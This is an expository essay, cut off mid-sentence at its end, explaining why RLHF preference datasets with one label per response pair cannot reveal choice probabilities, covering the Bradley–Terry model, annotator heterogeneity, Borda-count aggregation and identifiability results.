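# Why one label per response pair cannot reveal choice probabilities in RLHF preference data

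## Preference data and the Bradley–Terry model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of their answers. Developers use it for qualities that people can recognize but nobody can write down as a rule, such as tact or a fitting tone. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the basic procedure in three steps. Developers first train a language model to respond to users' questions. They then collect people's preferences between responses and use them to train a reward model, a second model that gives each response to a prompt a single score. Finally, they have the language model write many responses, score them with the reward model, and use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring responses more likely.

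RLHF became famous with the release of ChatGPT, and in early 2023 most of the interest in how developers train language models after the initial training on text was in RLHF. It is now one component among several. Lambert describes developers also fine-tuning models on example answers and running further reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Human preferences matter most where style and judgment count and a program can't check the answer.

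In RLHF, the language model is trained on scores from a reward model rather than directly on feedback from the people whose preferences it is supposed to satisfy. The reward model has limited evidence of those preferences because, for most pairs of responses, its training data contains only one choice by one person.

### How people produce the data

A preference dataset consists of response pairs. Each pair contains two responses to the same prompt, shown together to judge which is better. A label is one recorded judgment of one pair.

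In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) gathered short summaries of Reddit posts from several sources, including their current model, earlier models and the poster's own summary. Paid labelers compared these summaries in pairs. Before seeing the post, a labeler wrote down what each summary seemed to mean. The labeler then rated, on a nine-point scale, how confident they were that one summary was better than the other. The loss used to train the reward model includes only which summary the labeler preferred, so a nearly indifferent answer counts the same as a certain one.

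OpenAI then moved from summaries to instructions of every kind with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes a faster way to gather labels, in which a contractor ranks four to nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of *K* responses contains *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, so four responses yield 6 labeled pairs and nine yield 36.

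For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic had crowdworkers write their own prompts in open-ended conversations with a model. At each turn the worker saw two possible replies, picked the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from there. A typical conversation produced about four labeled pairs. For the harmlessness data, the workers tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the more harmful reply. Workers also rated how strong each preference was. The researchers dropped every pair with the weakest rating and weighted the rest equally, so near-ties are missing from the data.

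PRISM, an academic dataset, departs furthest from the pattern. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk with 21 language models, often about values or controversial subjects. Participants rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" instead of choosing between responses. The software recorded each rating as a number from 1 to 100, which participants did not see. Anyone who wants pair labels has to derive them by checking which of two responses scored higher.

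### Fitting the reward model

A reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model. Developers replace the final layer, which predicts the next word, with a small layer that outputs one number, *r*(*x*, *y*), the score of response *y* to prompt *x*. The data contain only labels, not correct scores, so developers need a rule that relates the scores of two responses to the probability of each label.

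The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. It concerns the choice probability of a pair, which is the probability that a judge drawn from a stated population, on a stated occasion, prefers the first response. The Bradley–Terry model sets this probability equal to the logistic function of the difference between the two scores:

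$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the scores of the two responses. Equal scores give a probability of one half. If the first response scores 1.35 and the second 0.50, the gap is 0.85. *e* to the power −0.85 is about 0.43, and 1/1.43 is about 0.70, so the model predicts that seven judges in ten would pick the first response. Only the gap enters the formula, so scores of 11.35 and 10.50 would give the same prediction. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and Stiennon and colleagues shifted the finished scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero.

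Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. For each pair, the log-loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the labeler actually made:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function. In the example, a label for the first response costs −ln 0.70, or about 0.36. A label for the second costs −ln 0.30, or about 1.20. Training lowers the average of this loss over the whole dataset.

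People read the fitted scores as statements about frequencies because of how the slope of the log-loss balances labels. At a gap of 0.85, each label for the first response pushes the gap up with a force of 0.30, and each label for the second pushes it down with a force of 0.70. If 100 labels of this pair split 70 to 30 in favor of the first response, the upward pushes total 70 × 0.30 = 21 and the downward pushes total 30 × 0.70 = 21, so the gap stays where it is. A different split would balance at a different gap. The log-loss therefore recovers a pair's choice probability when the pair has many labels.

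### Where the logistic curve comes from

The Bradley–Terry formula follows from an assumption about noise. Suppose a judge perceives the quality of each response as its score plus a random error, *r*₁ + ε₁ and *r*₂ + ε₂, and picks the response with the higher total. Suppose also that the errors are independent and each follows the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that statisticians use to model the largest of many random quantities. The probability that a Gumbel error falls below *t* is exp(−*e*^(−*t*)).

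Write Δ for the score gap *r*₁ − *r*₂. The first response wins when ε₂ is less than ε₁ + Δ. If ε₁ happens to equal *t*, the chance of this is exp(−*e*^(−(*t*+Δ))). Averaging over all values of *t*, each weighted by its Gumbel density, and then substituting *s* = *e*^(−*t*), gives

$$P = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-e^{-(t+\Delta)}}\, e^{-t} e^{-e^{-t}}\, dt = \int_0^{\infty} e^{-s(1+e^{-\Delta})}\, ds = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}$$

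which is the Bradley–Terry formula. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, spell out what this asks of preference data. In their version every response has a fixed true score, every annotator adds a personal bias to it, and a given annotator's choice is then fully determined. The randomness comes from which annotator happens to get the pair. They add that one can derive the same formula by putting the randomness in the act of comparing, so the formula does not settle where the variation between labels comes from.

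Assigning noise to each response, rather than to each pair, keeps the model consistent when there are more than two responses. For a single pair, it is enough to assume that the difference between the two errors follows a logistic distribution. With three responses, the difference between the first and third errors is the sum of the first–second and second–third differences, and the sum of two independent logistic variables is not logistic. Independent Gumbel noise on each response makes all three differences logistic. This is possible because the two differences being summed share the second response's error and so are not independent.

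Nothing about human judgment favors the Gumbel distribution over others. If the errors are Gaussian, the same reasoning leads to the model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927, which replaces the logistic curve with the cumulative Gaussian curve. A curve that turns a score difference into a choice probability is called a link function. These two links give similar probabilities at small score gaps but differ by a large factor at large ones. If the Gaussian curve is scaled so that it too gives 0.70 at a gap of 0.85, then at twice that gap the less-favored response wins 15.4% of the time under the logistic link and 14.7% under the Gaussian. At six times the original gap, it wins about 6 in 1,000 choices under the logistic link and fewer than 1 in 1,000 under the Gaussian.

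The formula also assumes that the noise has the same spread for every prompt, so a score gap of 0.85 must mean a 70% chance that the higher-scored response is chosen, whether the prompt asks for a recipe, a legal answer or a poem. In *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Sun (2024) gives a more general loss that divides the score gap by a measure of how hard the two responses are to evaluate, and notes that standard practice sets this measure to 1 everywhere. Some questions are harder to judge than others, and Sun compares ignoring this to using a single rating system for chess, Go and poker.

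### How many labels each pair receives

These are all claims about frequencies, and we can observe a frequency only by collecting more than one label for the same response pair. The main human datasets seldom contain such repeated labels.

| Dataset | Labeled response pairs | Labels per pair | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, helpful and harmless | about 162,000 (118,000 for helpfulness, 44,000 for harmlessness) | one, from the worker in the conversation | Bai and colleagues |
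| OpenAI, summarization | 64,832 | usually one | Stiennon and colleagues |
| OpenAI, InstructGPT | 6 to 36 from each of about 33,000 prompts | one for most pairs | *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* |
| PRISM | at most about 67,000, derived from 68,371 rated responses | one, from the participant in the conversation | Kirk and colleagues |

The InstructGPT range implies between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, but these pairs are far from independent. A contractor who ranks A above B and B above C has also ranked A above C, even if comparing A and C separately would have given a different result. The OpenAI team saw the effect of this dependence when they shuffled the pairs together as if they were independent. The reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, so they had to process all the pairs from one ranking together. The PRISM figure is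 an upper bound because it assumes that each of the 8,011 opening turns had four responses, which give six pairs. The 19,161 later turns give one pair each.

The InstructGPT paper cites "cost reasons" for collecting single labels, and Stiennon and colleagues did so to maximize the number of labels they could gather. In Anthropic's setup, only the worker who is chatting sees the two replies, so each pair gets one label. A later Anthropic paper, *Constitutional AI* (2022), also uses the singular when it describes this kind of data, saying that "a crowdworker" labels the better of two responses to a prompt.

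Each dataset includes some pairs that more than one person labeled. In the summarization project, 10–20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool, which the researchers used to compare labelers. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) found 3,217 pairs in this data with more than one annotator, with an average of 7.56 annotators each. (OpenAI's release also includes comparisons made for evaluation, so one should not read 3,217 as a share of the 64,832.) The summarization researchers picked out one pair as a hard case, in which four workers preferred one summary of a post by an anxious bride and three preferred the other. If only one worker had labeled this pair, as happened with most pairs, the dataset would show a win for one summary and no sign of disagreement.

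The contractors who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, a rate that could be computed only because some pairs were labeled by more than one contractor. But this rate is an average over many pairs, so it does not show which pairs split evenly and which were nearly unanimous. Anthropic researchers labeled about 320 test pairs that crowdworkers had already labeled, and the two groups agreed on only about 63%. Because the second labels came from a different population, they do not show how often crowdworkers would have chosen each reply, even for these pairs.

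PRISM has the least overlap between people. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, could not use it to study disagreement because each conversation has one participant and no two annotators rate the same item. Kirk and colleagues found 14 participants with prompts close to "Does God exist?", but each rated only the responses in their own conversation. A few participants did rate an identical response twice. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports 44 cases in which the same person gave the same response from the same model two scores that were 15 to 90 points apart. The search kept only differences of at least 15 points, so these cases show that such changes in score happen but cannot be used to estimate how common they are.

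Some newer datasets collect several labels for every pair. In MultiPref, for example, two crowdworkers and two experts label each pair. Jha says few corpora keep each annotator's label.

### The contrast with a leaderboard

People have long used the Bradley–Terry model for competitions where the same contestants meet repeatedly. Chess ratings, measured in Elo points, use the same curve on a different scale. Bai and colleagues multiply a reward-model gap by 174 to convert it to Elo points, so a gap of 0.85 corresponds to about 148 points.

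Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote between the answers of two language models, is a competition of this kind with the models as contestants. Sun and colleagues count 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each model took part in over 26,000 on average. The 130 models form 8,385 possible pairings, which gives an average of about 200 votes per pairing, although the votes are not spread evenly. One can calculate one model's win rate over another by counting these votes.

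In reward modeling, the items being compared are responses, and almost every response is new. Sun and colleagues note that N responses typically get N/2 comparisons, with each response compared once, to one other. They contrast this with a theoretical result that estimating N separate scores from random comparisons takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. For 100,000 responses, N/2 is 50,000, while N log N is about 1.15 million (using natural logarithms and ignoring a constant factor). InstructGPT's rankings compare each response with at least three others, but all of those comparisons come from a single contractor's ordering.

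The leaderboard collects repeated votes on the same pair of models, but the prompts and answers change from vote to vote. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) therefore defines the quantity behind such votes as the chance that a randomly chosen evaluator prefers one model to the other on prompts drawn from a fixed distribution. The leaderboard can measure how often people prefer one model to another across the prompts that visitors submit, but it is no better than a preference dataset for measuring how often they prefer one particular answer to another. A few repeated votes are also too few to detect a small preference. By Lee's formula, a 90% chance of detecting that a model wins 56% of the time, rather than 50%, requires about 731 votes.

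Reward modeling works because a neural network computes every score from the text of the prompt and the response, rather than estimating each response's score separately. A label on a question about fleas can therefore shift the scores of answers about ticks, and the model can score a response that no one has compared with another. Statisticians had already used this approach in sport to rate teams that had not yet played, predicting each rating from known features such as the team's composition or funding. Sun and colleagues trace this version of the Bradley–Terry model to work by Springall in 1973, who made the score a weighted sum of such features.

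One label per response pair cannot show how often people would choose each response, so nobody can check the Bradley–Terry assumption about those frequencies pair by pair. Any test has to combine labels from different prompts, using the reward model to do so. If the test fails, either the assumed noise or the reward function may be wrong.

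## Whose choice probability a label samples

If a reward model gives response A a 70% chance of beating response B, the number could describe one person who would choose A seven times in ten if asked repeatedly, or a population in which 70% of people prefer A. In a preference dataset, one annotator out of many usually judges each pair once, so the label depends both on who that annotator is and on how they happened to judge the pair that day.

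Person *i* chooses A on a given occasion with probability *p*ᵢ, the within-person probability. The share of the population that prefers A is the fraction of people whose *p*ᵢ is above one half. When a randomly drawn annotator judges the pair once, the probability of a label for A is *p̄*, the average of *p*ᵢ over all annotators. Developers pool labels from many people and leave the annotators' identities out of the reward model's input, so the Bradley–Terry model has to describe this average. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) treats the average as the preference information that pairwise data contain, however people arrived at their choices.

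### Three populations with the same 70%

Very different populations can share the same average choice probability. In every row of the table, a random person asked once has a 70% chance of choosing A.

| Population | Chance that one person chooses A if asked again | Share of people who prefer A | Two different people disagree | One person gives two different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers 70/30 | 70% for everyone | 100% | 42% | 42% |
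| 70% always choose A, 30% always choose B | 100% or 0% | 70% | 42% | 0% |
| 40% always choose A, 60% have no preference and pick at random | 100% or 50% | 40% | 42% | 30% |

Labels from different people cannot tell these populations apart. Each new annotator independently has a 70% chance of choosing A, so two annotators disagree 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time in every row, and a thousand annotators would produce about 700 labels for A. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that more data of this kind does not help. If two populations give the same distribution of anonymous labels, any test of which population produced the labels will be wrong at least half the time for one of the two.

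Asking the same people twice does separate wavering from division. Two different people disagree with probability 2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*), and one person gives two different answers with probability 2*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ). Averaging the second quantity over everyone and subtracting it from the first leaves

$$2\bar p(1-\bar p) - \mathbb{E}\big[2p_i(1-p_i)\big] = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p_i)$$

which Saravanan and colleagues derive in slightly different notation. The gap is zero when everyone wavers alike and 42 percentage points when everyone has a fixed opinion. Even a few repeats can be informative. If everyone wavers 70/30, the chance that ten people all repeat their first answer is 0.58 to the tenth power, or about 0.4%, and a single changed answer rules out a population in which nobody wavers. Asking only one person many times would show how steady that person is, but nothing about anyone else.

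The identity assumes that a person's two answers are independent given *p*ᵢ. Someone who recognizes the pair and repeats their earlier answer will look more decided than they are.

Repeated labels from the same person also cannot show when a forced choice hides a lack of preference. A person who clearly favors A on 40% of occasions and flips a coin on the rest chooses A 70% of the time, and so does someone who always has a preference and favors A on 70% of occasions. Telling the two apart requires letting annotators decline to choose. In simulations, Saravanan and colleagues tested rules for deciding whether to average over a disagreement, personalize the answer or ask for more information. A rule that used only anonymous labels performed near chance, while one that also used same-person repeats and abstentions reliably chose correctly.

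### Bradley–Terry without wavering

The Bradley–Terry formula can hold exactly even if each annotator would always choose the same response from a given pair. In the derivation by Sun and colleagues, which rests on three assumptions, all the randomness comes from which annotator is chosen.

Each response is assumed to have one fixed true score, which cannot change from day to day or depend on the response shown beside it.

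They also assume that this score plus the annotator's personal bias determines the choice, so the same annotator must give the same answer to the same pair every time. Under this assumption, an annotator also can't prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because each response has only one total of score and bias per annotator. Real annotators are not always so consistent, as the repeated PRISM ratings showed.

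Finally, they assume that the difference between an annotator's two biases is an independent draw from the standard logistic distribution, for every prompt and every pair of responses. This rules out prompts on which people differ more than usual. It also rules out lasting tastes, at least when the logistic differences come from giving every response its own independent Gumbel bias. With independent biases, an annotator's choice on one prompt would not help predict their choice on the next. But it does help if the annotator likes brevity, because they then have a positive bias toward most short responses.

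Under these assumptions, a pair with a choice probability of 0.7 belongs in the second row of the table. If the randomness instead comes from the act of comparing, the formula is the same but the pair belongs in the first row. Even a perfect Bradley–Terry fit therefore would not show whether 70% describes indecision or a divided public.

### Pooling people who each follow the model

Even if people have lasting tastes and each person's choices vary exactly as a Bradley–Terry model predicts, pooling their labels generally produces choice probabilities that no single Bradley–Terry model can match.

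In one example, annotators compare a long response A, a medium one B and a short one C. Half the annotators like detail and choose A over B and B over C, each 90% of the time. Each 90% preference is a score gap of ln 9, or about 2.20, so the gap between A and C is 4.39 and this group chooses A over C 98.8% of the time. The other half do not care about length and choose each response in any pair 50% of the time.

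| Comparison | Detail-lovers | Indifferent half | Pooled | Best single Bradley–Terry fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 90% | 50% | 70% | 66% |
| B over C | 90% | 50% | 70% | 66% |
| A over C | 98.8% | 50% | 74.4% | 79% |

Under a single Bradley–Terry model, a 70% choice probability corresponds to a score gap of 0.85. Two such gaps add up to 1.69, so A should beat C 84.5% of the time, rather than the pooled 74.4%. The figures differ because score gaps add, while pooling averages probabilities. Doubling the gap raises the detail-lovers' choice probability only from 90% to 98.8%, since it was already near certainty, and doesn't change the other half's.

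The last column assumes that people compared each pair equally often. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, Bradley–Terry training finds the model closest to the pooled probabilities. They measure distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (the extra log-loss from predicting the wrong probability) and weight each pair by how often people compared it. Here the closest model is wrong about all three pairs and describes neither group.

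*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves the general point by multiplying probabilities around a cycle. Under any Bradley–Terry model, the probability of A over B, times B over C, times C over A, equals the same product in the reverse direction. In the example above the products are 0.125 and 0.067, so no Bradley–Terry model fits them. The violation can be tiny. In the paper's own example, two equal groups score three responses 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 4. Under Bradley–Terry, the pooled probabilities of the second response beating the first and the third beating the second imply that the third beats the first 91.9% of the time, while the true figure is 91.7%.

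*A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) tested the opposite extreme by simulating two annotators, one who liked iced coffee and one who liked hot coffee. Each followed the Bradley–Terry rule, and their labels were pooled without recording who gave them. A model trained on these labels produced lukewarm coffee, which neither annotator liked. The paper then repeated the experiment with language models, using one simulated annotator who favored short sentences and one who favored long ones. The trained model wrote medium-length sentences much more often than either annotator's own model did. When a single simulated annotator liked both short and long sentences, training correctly produced both, so the problem in each experiment came from pooling two annotators' labels.

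### Hidden context and the Borda count

The annotator's identity is one example of hidden context, the term *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses for anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model. Hidden context also includes momentary noise in a person's judgment and differences in the instructions annotators received. The paper proves that training averages over hidden context, whatever its source, by the Borda count, which is the average probability that a response beats the other available responses.

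The reason lies in how the log-loss balances wins and losses. At the minimum, the number of wins that the model predicts for each response must equal the number it actually gets:

$$\sum_b \sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big) = \sum_b p(a,b)$$

where *p*(*a*, *b*) is the pooled probability that *a* beats *b*. The right-hand side is the Borda count multiplied by the number of responses. The left-hand side rises with *r*(*a*), so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. The theorem assumes a finite set of responses, uniformly random pairs, unlimited data and a reward function that can assign any score to any response. It also adds a small penalty on large scores, without which a response that always won would have no finite best score. Real preference data fall well short of these conditions, because most responses meet only one opponent and a neural network ties their scores together.

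A Borda ranking can differ from a ranking by average benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most of these users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. If mentioning the grant lowers benefit by 1 point for 80% of users and raises it by 10 points for the other 20%, the average benefit is +1.2. But the response that mentions the grant loses 80% of comparisons, so training gives it a lower score.

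The ranking also depends on which responses the developer chose to compare. In an example by Shirali and colleagues, one group of annotators scores three responses 6, 1 and 4, and an equally large group scores them 3, 9 and 4. The second response has a higher average score (5) than the first (4.5). Yet raising the third response's share of the sampled responses from 2% to 4% moves the first response above the second in the Borda ranking, even with unlimited labels. It is less clear how often this happens in practice. When the same researchers treated political groups in Pew Research Center surveys as annotator types, the Borda ranking matched the ranking by average score on most questions, possibly because the groups often gave similar answers.

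Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that training ranks responses by their average utility if people's deviations from that average are independent and identically distributed across responses, and the difference between two deviations has some probability of falling arbitrarily close to zero. These conditions are close to Sun and colleagues' third assumption but don't require the noise to be logistic. Lasting tastes violate them for the same reason they violate that assumption.

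No other training method can fix the problem using anonymous pairwise labels alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that any deterministic method will sometimes get the order of average utilities wrong, and Shirali and colleagues extend the impossibility to any continuous link function. The methods fail because populations with different average score gaps can produce the same distribution of labels. If everyone chooses A 70% of the time, the average score gap is 0.85. If half choose A 90% of the time and half choose it 50% of the time, A is still chosen 70% of the time overall, but the average gap is 1.10. If the two halves choose A 99% and 41% of the time, the overall rate is again 70% and the average gap is 2.12.

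Siththaranjan and colleagues also looked for hidden context in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They trained reward models that give each response a range of possible scores, then measured how much of the variation in scores the response itself explained. In one version of the method, it explained 89% for the helpfulness data, 77% for the harmlessness data and 53% for the two combined. The method therefore detected a difference the researchers already knew about, since the two datasets were labeled under different instructions. A low percentage alone would not tell them whether people disagreed with each other or individuals wavered, because both widen the range of scores.

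### What a third option adds

Some researchers want to recover the groups themselves, so they can train a model for each. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) shows that pairs are not enough for this when each person gives one label. In its model, a person's score for a response is a weighted sum of known features, such as length and warmth, and the weights differ from person to person. Pairs reveal only how much more common each set of weights is than its exact opposite. If half the population has one set of weights and the other half has the opposite set, every pair splits 50/50, just as it would if everyone were indifferent to everything.

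Choosing the best of three responses breaks this symmetry. Suppose that a short, a medium and a long response have length features of −1, 0 and 1, and that half the population weights length by 3 and the other half by −3. Only 4.7% of people would then choose the medium response, because nobody strongly prefers it. If everyone were indifferent, a third would choose it.

Chidambaram and colleagues restate a 2012 theorem by the economists Fox, Kim, Ryan and Bajari that choices among three or more options identify the full distribution of people's weights. The theorem requires that the features vary over a region around zero, that people's weights be unrelated to which responses they see, and that the distribution of weights have finite moments that do not grow too quickly. It also assumes unlimited annotators, scores that are linear in the features, and Bradley–Terry-style noise in each person's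 choices. Without three-way choices, one could collect many varied pairs from each known user, but the number of pairs needed per person grows with the number of weights.

*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for Gaussian noise. Its model lets the utilities of different responses be correlated, so that someone who likes one long answer tends to like others. If all the average utilities are equal, every pair splits 50/50 whatever the correlations are. They prove that with at least three responses, pairwise choices always leave infinitely many correlation patterns possible, while best-of-three choices identify both the averages and the correlations. Identification requires fixing the arbitrary zero point and scale of the utilities, and assumes that no combination of the utilities, apart from their common level, is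 constant.

Replacing pairs with triples may bring modest gains in practice. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated three personality types, two of them exact opposites, and trained a separate language model for each type they inferred. Moving from pairs to triples raised accuracy for the opposed types from 52% and 55% to 58% each, but lowered it for the third type from 65% to 63%. Training on the true types gave 71–77% accuracy. InstructGPT's data already includes rankings of more than two responses, but the reward model's loss splits them into pairs and so doesn't use the extra information.

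A three-way choice still cannot replace asking the same person twice. A dataset with one three-way choice per person would look exactly the same whether people kept the same weights for life or drew new ones at random before every judgment.

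## What a single label can and cannot identify

A thousand anonymous labels of one response pair would show how often people choose each response, but not whether a split comes from individuals wavering or from people disagreeing with each other. Most pairs in preference data have only one label, which records a single choice and doesn't show how often people would make it.

### One pair, one label

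Here, a pair's choice probability *p* is the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers response A to response B. The likelihood of a value of *p* is the probability of the recorded label given that value, which is *p* for a label favoring A and 1 − *p* for a label favoring B. The best-fitting value is therefore 1 after a label for A and 0 after a label for B, even if the population splits evenly. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a probability of 0 or 1 corresponds to an infinite gap between the two responses' scores, so training on this label would keep widening the gap if no other data affected those scores.

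The best-fitting value of *p* is right on average. If *p* is 0.7, the estimate is 1 in 70% of cases and 0 in the other 30%, which averages to 0.7. But each estimate is off by at least 0.3, and the average squared error is 0.21. Always guessing 0.5, whatever the label, would give a squared error of only 0.04. That guess has a lower average squared error than the best-fitting value whenever *p* is between about 0.15 and 0.85. After a label for A, a 95% confidence interval that uses only this label has to run from 0.05 to 1.

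One label is even less use for questions about disagreement. The chance that two annotators both choose A is *p*², and the chance that they disagree is 2*p*(1 − *p*). Any estimate computed from one label has only two possible values, *T*_A after a label for A and *T*_B after a label for B. Its expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}[T] = p\,T_A + (1-p)\,T_B = T_B + (T_A - T_B)\,p$$

which is a straight line in *p*. Both *p*² and *p*(1 − *p*) are curves, and a straight line meets either of them at no more than two points, so no choice of *T*_A and *T*_B is right on average for every *p*. For example, an estimate of *p*(1 − *p*) that is right for unanimous pairs has to be 0 after either label, and it then gives 0 for evenly split pairs too. Adding randomness to the estimate doesn't help, since averaging over the randomness gives another straight line.

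This is the simplest case of a classical theorem. With *n* independent labels of the same pair, the quantities that have an unbiased estimate (one that is right on average for every *p*) are exactly the polynomials in *p* of degree at most *n*. *V-ECE* (2026) credits the theorem to Paul Halmos in 1946, while Lengyel, in *Note on the Unbiased Estimation of a Function of the Parameter*, credits Andrey Kolmogorov in 1950. One direction holds because the probability of each sequence of *n* labels is a product of *n* factors, each *p* or 1 − *p*, so the expected value of any estimate is a polynomial of degree at most *n*. Two labels are enough for *p*(1 − *p*), which has degree 2. The Bradley–Terry score gap, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), is not a polynomial, so it has no unbiased estimate from any fixed number of labels, although the bias can become small when there are many.

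Bias matters here because preference datasets contain so many pairs. Averaging over 100,000 pairs would cancel the random errors of unbiased estimates, however poor each one was, but not a bias that the estimates share.

### Two worlds with the same labels

Suppose two language models, A and B, each answer the same 10,000 prompts, and one annotator judges each pair of answers. Model A wins 70% of the time. This could happen if every pair has a choice probability of 0.7. It could also happen if annotators would be unanimous about every pair, preferring A's response on a random 70% of prompts and B's on the rest.

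The labels have the same distribution in both worlds. If every pair has *p* = 0.7, each label favors A with probability 0.7, independently of the others. If every pair is unanimous, each label depends only on which kind of prompt was drawn, and a prompt that favors A is drawn with probability 0.7, again independently. Any particular sequence of *n* labels, *k* of them for A, therefore has probability 0.7^*k* × 0.3^(*n* − *k*) in either world, so collecting more pairs does not help tell the worlds apart. The argument requires that no pair appears twice and that nothing visible in a prompt or its responses is related to which model wins.

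Labels from a second annotator for each pair would distinguish the first two worlds. The table adds a third, in which half the pairs have *p* = 0.9 and half have *p* = 0.5.

| World | One annotator chooses A | Two annotators both choose A | Both choose B | They disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.7 for every pair | 70% | 49% | 9% | 42% |
| *p* = 0.9 for half the pairs, 0.5 for the other half | 70% | 53% | 13% | 34% |
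| *p* = 1 for 70% of pairs, 0 for the rest | 70% | 70% | 30% | 0% |

Saravanan and colleagues describe an ambiguity about why people disagree on a given pair, which remains no matter how many different people label that pair. The worlds here differ instead in how *p* varies from one pair to the next, so a label from a second person helps distinguish them.

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the same problem with X-rays. In its example, a model gives each scan in a large set a 50% chance of showing a bone that needs a cast. Either every scan is ambiguous, or half show a bone that clearly needs a cast and half show one that clearly does not. With one label per scan, the labels split evenly in both cases. If two doctors label each scan, they disagree half the time in the first case and never in the second. A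 developer can always get a second label for a response pair by showing it to another annotator, which is impossible for medical outcomes that occur only once per patient.

The difference matters when choosing which response to show. If every pair has *p* = 0.7, always showing A's response satisfies 70% of people on each prompt, the most any choice can satisfy. If people are unanimous on every pair, showing A's response on the prompts where they prefer it and B's on the others satisfies everyone.

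It is natural to blame the ambiguity on measuring each pair only once, but the yes-or-no form of the measurement is just as important. Chen and Lei (2025), in *Compound Estimation for Binomials*, contrast yes-or-no data with measurements that have Gaussian noise. If each pair gave a number equal to its true value plus Gaussian noise of known spread, any extra spread in the data would have to come from real differences between pairs. Under mild conditions, one such measurement per pair would identify the whole distribution of true values. Yes-or-no labels cannot have extra spread, because their variance depends only on the average of *p*:

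$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \mathbb{E}[p(1-p)] + \mathrm{Var}(p)$$

*p̄* is the average of *p* over pairs. The left side is 0.21 in all three worlds. The 0.21 comes entirely from disagreement within pairs when every pair has *p* = 0.7, and entirely from differences between pairs when annotators are unanimous on every pair.

*Learning Populations of Parameters* (2017) gives the general rule that, with *t* observations of each unit, the data depend on the distribution of *p* only through the averages of *p*, *p*², …, *p*^*t*. With one label per pair, they depend only on the average of *p*. Researchers often get around this kind of limit by assuming that *p* follows a distribution from a simple family such as the beta, as *Binomial Mixture Model With U-shape Constraint* (2021) notes. That assumption is too weak for single labels, because a beta distribution with an average of 0.7 can cluster tightly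 around 0.7 or pile up near 0 and 1, and the labels would look the same.

### What single labels do identify

Statisticians call a quantity identified if the distribution of the observable data fixes it uniquely. Single labels identify the average of *p* over any group of pairs defined by visible features, such as the prompt's subject or the difference in length between the responses. If A wins 900 of 1,000 comparisons about cooking, its average choice probability on such prompts is about 90%, give or take two percentage points. The groups may overlap, and single labels also identify averages weighted by any visible feature.

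Group averages limit what can be true of individual pairs. Suppose that half the prompts are about cooking, where A wins 90% of the time, and half are about law, where it wins 50%. Then *p* cannot be 0.7 for every pair. Two annotators would disagree on at most 34% of pairs, which would happen if *p* were 0.9 for every cooking pair and 0.5 for every legal pair. Finer groups can lower this maximum. The minimum stays at zero however fine the groups are, because annotators might be unanimous on every pair.

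Single labels can show that choice probabilities differ between pairs, but they cannot rule out that people are unanimous on every pair, because every label could record what everyone would have chosen. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point about predictions of one-off events, such as whether a patient survives five years. Observed outcomes alone do not show whether the true probabilities are fractions or are all 0 and 1.

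They also prove that multi-accuracy is equivalent, up to small errors, to passing a certain kind of test. A predictor is multi-accurate if its predictions have the right average in every group of a chosen collection. In the test, a tester receives cases with either real outcomes or outcomes simulated from the predictor, and must say which kind they are without seeing the predictions. The predictor passes if testers who can use only those groups, or closely related rules, cannot tell the difference. In the example with 10,000 prompts, predicting 0.7 for every pair would pass even if every pair were unanimous.

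Another thing that single labels can show is which of two reward models predicts choice probabilities better. For a prediction *q*, the squared error is

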